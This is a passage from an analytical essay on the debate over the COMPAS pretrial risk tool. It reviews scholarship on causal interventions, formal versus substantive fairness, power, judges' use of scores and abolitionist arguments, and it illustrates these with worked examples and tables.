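Mayson's main claim needs little experimental support because it follows from the definition of an accurate forecast. Applying her remedies is harder because it first requires finding out how much the arrest data are distorted for each offence. Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest that the data may be distorted in opposite directions for drug offences and assaults.

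### Looking for causes

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, begin with the ProPublica story but think the basic ethical question about risk tools is what they are for. In the 1920s, professionals interviewed offenders to decide how to treat them. By the 1970s, many officials had lost faith in rehabilitation, and developers turned to statistical tools based on fixed facts such as age and criminal record. Courts could use these tools to decide whom not to release, but the tools gave little guidance on how to make anyone less likely to reoffend. Later tools also covered problems that staff could address, such as drug use and unemployment. COMPAS follows this pattern, with one half for risks and the other for needs.

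Barabas and colleagues argue that adding needs did not solve the problem, because developers still chose them mostly by how well they predicted reoffending. Heavy policing, for example, can lead to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict rearrest, but a course that reduces it will not reduce arrests while the heavy policing continues. A real cause can also fail to predict reoffending. If nearly every defendant is poor, poverty will not help predict which defendants reoffend, even if it is a major reason they are in court.

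They would use machine learning to suggest possible causes and then run experiments to see what works, ideally by assigning people to different programmes at random. One trial in Philadelphia compared light and intensive supervision of low-risk offenders, and by their account light supervision reduced new crime more. But someone had to predict who was low risk before the trial could begin, so prediction and intervention are not really alternatives.

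The statistical argument is sound, since a good predictor need not be a cause, but it is hard to put into practice because there are too few experiments. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey of American criminal justice programmes in which only 16 percent of evaluations used random assignment. This supports their complaint that the system rarely tests what it does, but it also means that much of the knowledge a court would need to follow their advice does not exist yet.

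### Formal and substantive fairness

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) connects these criticisms to the conflict between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's. It borrows a distinction from legal and political philosophy between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard when making a decision. For example, a college might admit the applicants with the best grades, even if some applicants went to much worse schools than others. Substantive equality means also considering the differences between the schools, and whether the decision adds to a disadvantage that society created.

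Green thinks both sides of the COMPAS dispute asked for formal fairness, because both looked only at the score and the outcome. Like Chiappa and Isaac, he considers a tool that never makes a mistake. Using it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because they would reoffend at a higher rate. Green attributes that higher rate largely to past and present discrimination, so his objection to jailing people because of it is close to Hellman's argument about compounding injustice.

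By ProPublica's counts, a tool that predicted perfectly would halve the racial gap in higher-risk labels, from 24 percentage points to 12. Green is right that a gap would remain, but he is too quick to dismiss greater accuracy as a reform.

Green proposes two kinds of change. One is to reduce the differences in risk through better schooling, welfare and housing. The other is to make a high score less harmful, which eases the conflict between the measures, as a bail example shows. The example uses the false positive rates from the earlier example of equal predictive values, 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The table shows the total jail time under two bail policies for 100 people of each race who would not reoffend.

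| What a higher-risk label leads to | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days in jail | 1,260 days | 780 days | 480 days |
| 2 days in jail, then supervised release | 84 days | 52 days | 32 days |

Under the first policy, the county can either keep a label that means the same thing for both races and accept the 480 extra days, or equalise the error rates and have a label that means different things for each race. Under the second policy, the county has the same choice, but keeping the label's meaning the same means accepting 32 extra days.

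"Escape" is too strong a word for this, because the theorems still hold and harmless Black defendants still spend 1.6 times as long in jail as harmless white ones. Under the second policy, people who will reoffend also get out 28 days sooner, a drawback that Green hardly discusses. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how much supervision reduces crime, the kind of question that Barabas and colleagues want courts to test.

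Green and Mayson go further and suggest responding to a high score with help instead of jail. Mayson notes that a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would then be less of a concern, since the mistake would bring them extra support. But people could then object to the false negatives instead. COMPAS gave a low-risk label to a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended, so white defendants who needed help would be more likely to miss out on it.

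### Studying algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", his term for whole organisations that use software to make decisions. Researchers would look at who sets the goals, how those goals become rules, and how staff apply the rules to individual people.

The goals are a problem because officials seldom state them in advance. Narayanan draws on *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that administrators usually discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies. Developers need a precise target before they can build a predictive model, and they may end up choosing it themselves. Northpointe chose what COMPAS's general score predicts and which scores count as medium risk, and no legislature voted on either choice.

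Judges who overrule a risk score often do so because the defendant is young, according to research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that Narayanan cites. Youth raises the chance of reoffending, but many people think it also makes a person less to blame. If the young defendant reoffends, a study that measures only predictive accuracy will count the judge's decision as a mistake, whereas a study of the whole court could examine whether the judge had a good reason for it.

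Narayanan would also quantify what officials now judge by intuition, such as the harm of detention and the cost of having people review a tool's decisions. So far this is mainly a research agenda. Bahl and colleagues came closest to such a study for COMPAS when they compared Broward's courts before and after the courts adopted it, but they did not examine how the judges reasoned.

### Compared with what?

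A judge who stops using COMPAS still has to predict who will reoffend, and Mayson expects those predictions to be worse than a tool's. The judge will look at much the same facts, above all the criminal record, and may add biases that nobody can audit. Mayson cites a 2016 review of tools used in probation and parole, which found "overwhelming evidence" that structured assessments are more accurate than unstructured ones. She also cites a study of federal cases in which Black defendants were 1.75 times as likely as similar white defendants to face a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence. The study is evidence that discretion can produce racial disparities, though it concerned prosecutors rather than judges.

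The most impressive figures come from a simulation of bail decisions by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), which Narayanan quotes. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. But the algorithm was not COMPAS, and the simulation assumed that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, which they often don't do in practice. Mayson herself says the evidence that tools beat judges "is not watertight" and depends on the tool.

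Green replies that a state need not choose between a flawed algorithm and a biased judge, because it could instead detain far fewer people. This is a good answer for a legislature but less useful to a judge, who cannot abolish pretrial detention and must decide each case with or without a score.

Green also believes that risk tools make detention look legitimate and so hold back the larger reform. The simulation suggests that a state could instead use a tool to see how many people it can safely release, which would be consistent with the fall in detention in New Jersey.

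### Small repairs and large reforms

Error rates can reveal an injustice even if equalising them is the wrong way to fix it. Mayson would use predictive tools to find out where racial disparities come from. Some developers have found that past arrests and misdemeanour convictions are weaker predictors of future risk for Black people than for others. This suggests that police had been arresting Black people too readily, and gives a city a reason to change its policing as well as its software. Narayanan also accepts error rates as a diagnostic. He credits public scrutiny of algorithms with some corrections, such as British police changing a risk tool after complaints that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

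He is less sure how such corrections affect the chances of deeper reform. He calls fairness work on these tools "a bandage for a bandage", because the tool itself often covers up a broken institution. But he concedes that nobody has established whether small improvements prevent larger ones, and that the claim is "hard to test empirically". A test would have to compare similar places that did and did not correct their tools, over years, to see which changed their laws.

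Some evidence supports the larger reforms. Green cites studies in which wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduced crime. Mayson cites an estimate that ten more community nonprofits per 100,000 residents lower a city's murder rate by 9 percent and its violent crime rate by 6 percent. But these results concern crime in general and do not show how far such policies would narrow the racial gap in risk. Mayson also admits that there is little evidence on what keeps a particular high-risk person from offending, which a court would need to know before offering that person support instead of confinement.

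## The argument that the dispute is about power

Most studies of COMPAS examine defendants, although judges, officials and the company decide what to do with them. Chelsea Barabas, who had earlier urged courts to look for the causes of crime, addressed this imbalance with a different group of researchers in *Studying up* (2020). They asked data scientists to study the people who hold authority in the courts.

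The phrase "studying up" comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who argued in 1972 that her field had neglected the powerful. It means analysing the upper end of a social hierarchy. For an algorithm, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021), that end includes the companies, regulators and social groups that benefit most from it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Nader's essay along with a 2022 paper subtitled "Why talk about bias when we mean power?"

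### A risk score for judges

Barabas and her collaborators built a risk score that rates judges. MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls it a "speculative project" that "flipped the script". The score predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the Constitution, much as many bail tools predict a defendant's "failure to appear" in court. The developers define failure to adhere as any bail decision that leaves someone in jail for more than 48 hours.

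*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains the choice. In the jurisdiction it studied, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the person is still in jail 24 hours later. The paper treats any longer detention as a sign that the judge set bail the person could not afford, without due process.

The researchers reused court records from an earlier study of bail decisions. State officials had paused that study because they thought it politically risky to let anyone use the state's data to ask questions about judges. The researchers also searched the web for each judge's age, marital status and education, which courts record for defendants but not for judges. The best of their three types of model had an AUC of 0.79.

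They call this a substantial improvement on existing tools and cite 65 percent for COMPAS, but that figure is its accuracy. Its AUC in Broward County is about 0.70. The outcomes are also too different to compare usefully, since one is a bail decision and the other is what a person does over two years. The definition of failure is too broad because it includes judges who held the required review and had lawful reasons for keeping bail in place.

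The score is therefore poor evidence about any particular judge, but it works well as a demonstration, because a judge might raise much the same objections to it that defendants can raise to COMPAS. He might object that his age doesn't show whether he will obey the law, that other judges' behaviour doesn't predict his own, and that "failure to adhere" is a loaded name for an outcome he had no part in choosing.

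The paused study is better evidence about power than the COMPAS score itself. Reporters could download the criminal records of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, but officials in another state were able to stop a study of judges.

A more rigorous study of judges, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate how often Black and white defendants would commit misconduct if released. It attributes two thirds of the racial gap in release rates to judges treating Black and white defendants differently when they had the same potential for misconduct. The measure counts such differences whatever their cause, so it does not by itself show that judges were prejudiced.

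### Three limits of fairness measures

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe make the argument about power more precise. They separate what the decision-maker cares about, which they call "merit", from what the person affected by the decision cares about, which they call the outcome. In hiring, merit is the worker's productivity and the outcome is the worker's income. In a bail decision, merit means not reoffending and the outcome is the number of days the defendant spends in jail.

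| Perspective | What it examines | In a bail court |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the decision treats people of equal merit alike | Whether reoffending or error rates differ by race |
| Inequality | How the decision changes outcomes in the whole population | How many days each person spends in jail |
| Power | Who chooses the goal, and whose welfare it serves | Who decided to predict rearrest, and whose freedom counts most |

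Their first criticism is that fairness measures allow any inequality that merit justifies. Suppose a firm hires everyone from two groups of equal size, and 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other are productive. This hiring fails predictive parity. The firm then buys a perfect test and keeps only the productive workers. Parity now holds, but 30 percent of the workers have lost their jobs.

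They also object that fairness measures ignore inequality outside the algorithm. In one of their examples, the government pays a firm to hire people from a group that is already worse off. The firm hires some less productive people from that group, so predictive parity fails. Ending the subsidy restores parity but raises the share of the population with nothing from zero to a quarter.

The third criticism is that comparing groups hides inequality within them. In another example, one group's applicants vary widely in productivity, and the other's are all middling. If a firm hires everyone worth the wage, its hires from the first group are more productive on average. If a law requires equal averages, the firm can comply by rejecting the less productive half of the second group. A quarter of all applicants then miss out on jobs they would have gotten, and nobody in either group gains one.

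These examples prove that a fairer algorithm can make people worse off, but not that it usually does. The first also depends on counting a job for an unproductive worker as a pure gain. In bail decisions, the people who lose from a more accurate tool are those who would have reoffended, so a court also has to consider their victims.

### Working back from decisions to values

To study power, Kasy and Abebe reverse the usual calculation. Instead of starting with values and finding the best decision, they start with the decisions and find the values that would justify them. A "welfare weight" is the value a decision-maker puts on one more unit of benefit to a particular person. If the decision-maker gives a benefit only when it is worth its cost, then for everyone who receives it:

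welfare weight > cost of the decision / benefit to the person

For everyone who doesn't receive it, the weight must be below that ratio.

Suppose releasing a defendant costs a county $600 in supervision. Release would give Ann 30 extra days of freedom and Bill 60. If the county releases Ann and detains Bill, it acts as if a day of Ann's freedom is worth more than $20 and a day of Bill's is worth less than $10.

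Kasy and Abebe treat such weights as one measure of social power. Their method could show that a court values some people's freedom less than others', even if it claims to value everyone's equally. They did not apply it to COMPAS, and doing so would be difficult. If Bill's higher risk of committing a crime raises the expected cost of releasing him to $1,800, then his weight need only be below $30 a day, and the county might value both people's freedom at $25 a day. To find out whether the weights differ, a researcher would need a good estimate of Bill's risk, which brings back the dispute over arrest data.

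A group's interests can also be given a high weight without the group having any power. A county may value the welfare of children highly, for example, without giving them any say in its decisions. The calculation can show whose interests a policy favours, but finding out who chose it requires looking at contracts, laws and meetings.

### Jail time under three sets of scores

Kasy and Abebe used ProPublica's data to compare fairness with inequality. They estimated how COMPAS scores affected time in jail, then calculated what would happen under two hypothetical sets of scores. In the first, every Black defendant's score falls by one point and every white defendant's rises by one. In the second, which represents perfect prediction, everyone who later reoffended gets a 10 and everyone else gets a 1.

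| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, of Black defendants labelled higher risk | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Reoffended, of white defendants labelled higher risk | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average jail time, Black defendants | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
| Average jail time, white defendants | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
| Racial gap in jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |
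| Spread of jail time across the middle half of defendants | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

They conclude that predictive parity improves from left to right while inequality grows between and within races. The figures support this for the move from adjusted to actual scores, but the racial gap in jail time shrinks slightly with perfect prediction.

The much wider spread of jail time in the last column comes partly from how Kasy and Abebe set up the scenario. Perfect prediction reduces the share of Black defendants labelled higher risk from 59 to 52 percent, yet their average jail time rises by 13 days, probably because every reoffender now gets the maximum score. The spread also grows when harmless people go home sooner, which few people would call an injustice. Kasy and Abebe answer this kind of objection much as Green does, by arguing that society helps to create the differences in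 reoffending.

Their first scenario is more useful to policymakers. Moving scores by one point would nearly halve the racial gap in jail time, while the average for all defendants would rise only from 43.6 to 44.2 days. White defendants would spend about a week longer in jail, and the table doesn't include any change in crime. Kasy and Abebe also make what they call a strong assumption, that scores differ only by chance among people with the same recorded age, sex, race, charge and criminal history. This may well be false, since people with higher scores may also be poorer, as ProPublica acknowledged.

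### Who chose the statistics

The legal scholar and criminologist Melissa Hamilton studied the role of power within the exchange between ProPublica and Northpointe. Her paper *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how people use language to gain or keep authority. She writes that ProPublica had a national audience, while Northpointe had the prestige of a scientific company. She concentrates on Northpointe because it earns money from COMPAS.

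Northpointe had dismissed false positive and false negative rates as "model errors" and preferred what it called "target population errors". Hamilton searched the company's earlier public documents and found neither term. She argues that Northpointe made its own inventions look like established science by capitalising them throughout its reply.

She also found that the company did not apply its objection consistently. A 2017 edition of its guide cited similar error rates across groups in a California county as "providing evidence of model error fairness". This is her most damaging finding, because the company had told ProPublica that comparing those rates was the wrong way to test for bias. She sees another contradiction in Northpointe's use of AUC, which is calculated from the same error rates. This argument is weaker, because a company can consistently use the rates to measure how well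 scores rank people within each race while rejecting comparisons between races at a single cutoff.

Hamilton lists four omissions from Northpointe's reply:

- It did not discuss the company's conflict of interest.
- It did not acknowledge that researchers widely accept the error rates it rejected.
- It did not test whether the racial gaps in its own preferred measures were statistically significant.
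- It ignored most other definitions of fairness.

The company also described the standard regression test for bias but did not run it. Hamilton ran it and found that the odds of reoffending were 1.14 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants with the same decile score, a small but statistically significant difference. Flores and colleagues had found a ratio of 1.09 after also adjusting for age and sex.

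Self-interest does not easily explain this last omission, because publishing the result might have helped Northpointe. The result contradicts the company's claim of parity, but it also contradicts the charge that the scores exaggerate Black defendants' risk. A textual analysis can show that a reply left something out, but it can seldom show the reason.

Hamilton's own statistics also involve choices. She concludes that several other measures "strongly support" overprediction for Black defendants. One is the average score of people who did not reoffend, which was 4.22 for Black defendants and 2.94 for white ones. Another is the share labelled higher risk, which was 58 percent for Black defendants and 33 percent for white ones. Both differences largely reflect Black defendants' higher average scores, so they are not independent evidence of bias. Like ProPublica, she also compares the share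 labelled higher risk with the share who reoffended. She calls the result a failure of calibration, but notes that the apparent overprediction for Black defendants disappears at a cutoff of 8.

Her study explains how each side presented its choice of measure as the correct one. ProPublica did this when it called a regression result the isolated effect of race. But the impossibility proofs mean that two honest researchers with no product or story to defend could have disagreed in the same way.

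### Who had the data to argue

Eric Loomis could not have taken part in this exchange. The Wisconsin court had reasoned that he could challenge his COMPAS score by checking the information behind it. In *How to Argue with an Algorithm*, Washington (2017) examines that reasoning and criticises legal scholars for overlooking how to conduct courtroom debates about algorithmic predictions. In her 2018 presentation for Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre, she defined an argument as evidence and reasoning that support a claim, and used the COMPAS dispute to show the value of open data.

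Loomis, whose sentence was at stake, could correct his own answers. But to test whether people with similar answers usually reoffended, he would have needed the scores and later records of many other people. He had neither those records nor the formula. ProPublica had such records for Broward County, and Northpointe had the formula as well.

Slides from the same conference panel advise governments to buy such software only if the contract guarantees continuing documentation, limits what the company can keep secret and settles who owns the data. A defence lawyer could then hire an expert to run the kind of test ProPublica ran. Open data would reduce the imbalance of power but not remove it, because the lawyer would still need money to pay the expert.

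### The insurers' argument

The idea that fairness means treating equal risks equally is much older than COMPAS. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) traces attempts to calculate what is fair back to the seventeenth century. Ochigame criticises the current "corporate-sponsored field of research" for trying to define fairness mathematically before governments regulate, or so that they don't have to.

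Insurers use the term "actuarial fairness" for the principle that people with the same risk should pay the same premium. Civil rights groups attacked redlining in insurance, and by the late 1970s women's groups were attacking prices based on sex. Insurers answered with statistics showing that sex was strongly correlated with the events they insured against. According to MIT Media Lab's *Supposedly fair algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*, the activists lost because they argued about whether the statistics were accurate, which meant accepting that accurate statistics would justify the prices.

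The parallel with COMPAS is close, and Northpointe itself compares risk scoring to car insurance. A critic who says only that the scores are wrong for Black defendants has little left to object to if the company improves them. But a practice based on accurate statistics can still be illegal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles city department could not make women pay more than men into its pension fund, although women live longer on average, because the law protects individual employees from sex discrimination.

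### The abolitionist case

Prison abolitionists want to replace imprisonment and policing with other ways of preventing and repairing harm. They oppose even risk scores that are accurate and fair by every statistical measure, because the scores help to justify detention. Green (2020) likewise warns in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that "fair" algorithms can reinforce discrimination.

In *Refusal in Data Ethics*, Barabas (2022) argues that researchers should sometimes decline to work on systems like COMPAS. Barabas doubts that proving harm with data changes much, since evidence of racial harm has seldom brought accountability and gathering more can delay action. Researchers also tend to study what courts happen to record, such as recidivism, which is easy to count but shows almost nothing about how people live after prison.

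Barabas gives an example from her own work. While her team was negotiating for a state's court data, an official suggested they evaluate pretrial electronic monitoring. They consulted James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against such monitoring. He pointed to a widely cited study that had adjusted for 122 characteristics but left out employment, housing and how strict the supervising officer was. The team decided that a study based only on court records would have similar gaps and could hide the harm monitoring does, so they turned the project down.

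That was a sound decision, and people who aren't abolitionists can agree with it. The general case for refusal is harder to accept. ProPublica's audit used limited court data, and it helped bring about the warning about race that Wisconsin judges must now read. Barabas could fairly reply that the same judges still see the scores. But without the audit, the public would have had little besides the company's own validation studies.

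Abolitionists and defence lawyers may also want different things from the same score. Some lawyers in New Jersey oppose risk assessment but still use a client's low score to argue for release. The Intercept reports that scores make pretrial decisions look scientific and weaken the objection that ending cash bail will free dangerous people. This may benefit defendants who cannot pay bail.

### What a court could do with the argument

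The argument about power explains things that error rates cannot, such as why courts score defendants but not judges and why a company could choose which outcome to predict and where to set the cutoffs. It does not explain the size of the racial gaps in Broward; that still requires base rates, scores and arrest records. It also gives a judge little help with an individual bail decision, since the judge cannot change who owns the data or who chose the goal.

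Some rules would follow from the argument about power, however. *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, by the advocacy group Upturn, argues that if courts use scores at all, they should use them only to identify people they can release immediately and people who need supportive services. Under this rule, a score could never justify detention. Courts could apply the rule now, and it would limit the harm from a mistaken high score.

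The racial gap would still matter if Broward's judges immediately released everyone with a low-risk label. They would release 77 percent of the white defendants who would not reoffend and 55 percent of the Black ones. The other defendants would have to wait for a hearing held without the score, and among those who would not reoffend, more would be Black than white. A court that adopted this rule would still have to monitor the error rates.

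Judges also have their own reasons for using scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) uses qualitative research in four large American criminal courts to examine how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of risk scores in pretrial decisions. If a score helps a judge defend a decision, the judge has a reason to use it besides its accuracy. To guard against this, a court could require judges to explain a decision to detain without mentioning the score.

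Defenders of algorithms reply that human power is harder to inspect. According to Joi Ito's summary, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that people can invent reasons after the fact or be unaware of their own bias, whereas researchers can change an algorithm's inputs and see how its output changes.

Evidence from New York gives this reply some support. Hell Gate, a local news site, reports on a study in which judges departed from a pretrial tool's advice more often for Black and Hispanic people. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail for Black people at a rate 51 percent higher than for white people. Researchers could detect this pattern because they could compare the judges' decisions with the tool's advice. The reply is less convincing for COMPAS because defendants and independent researchers cannot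 run its secret formula with different inputs.
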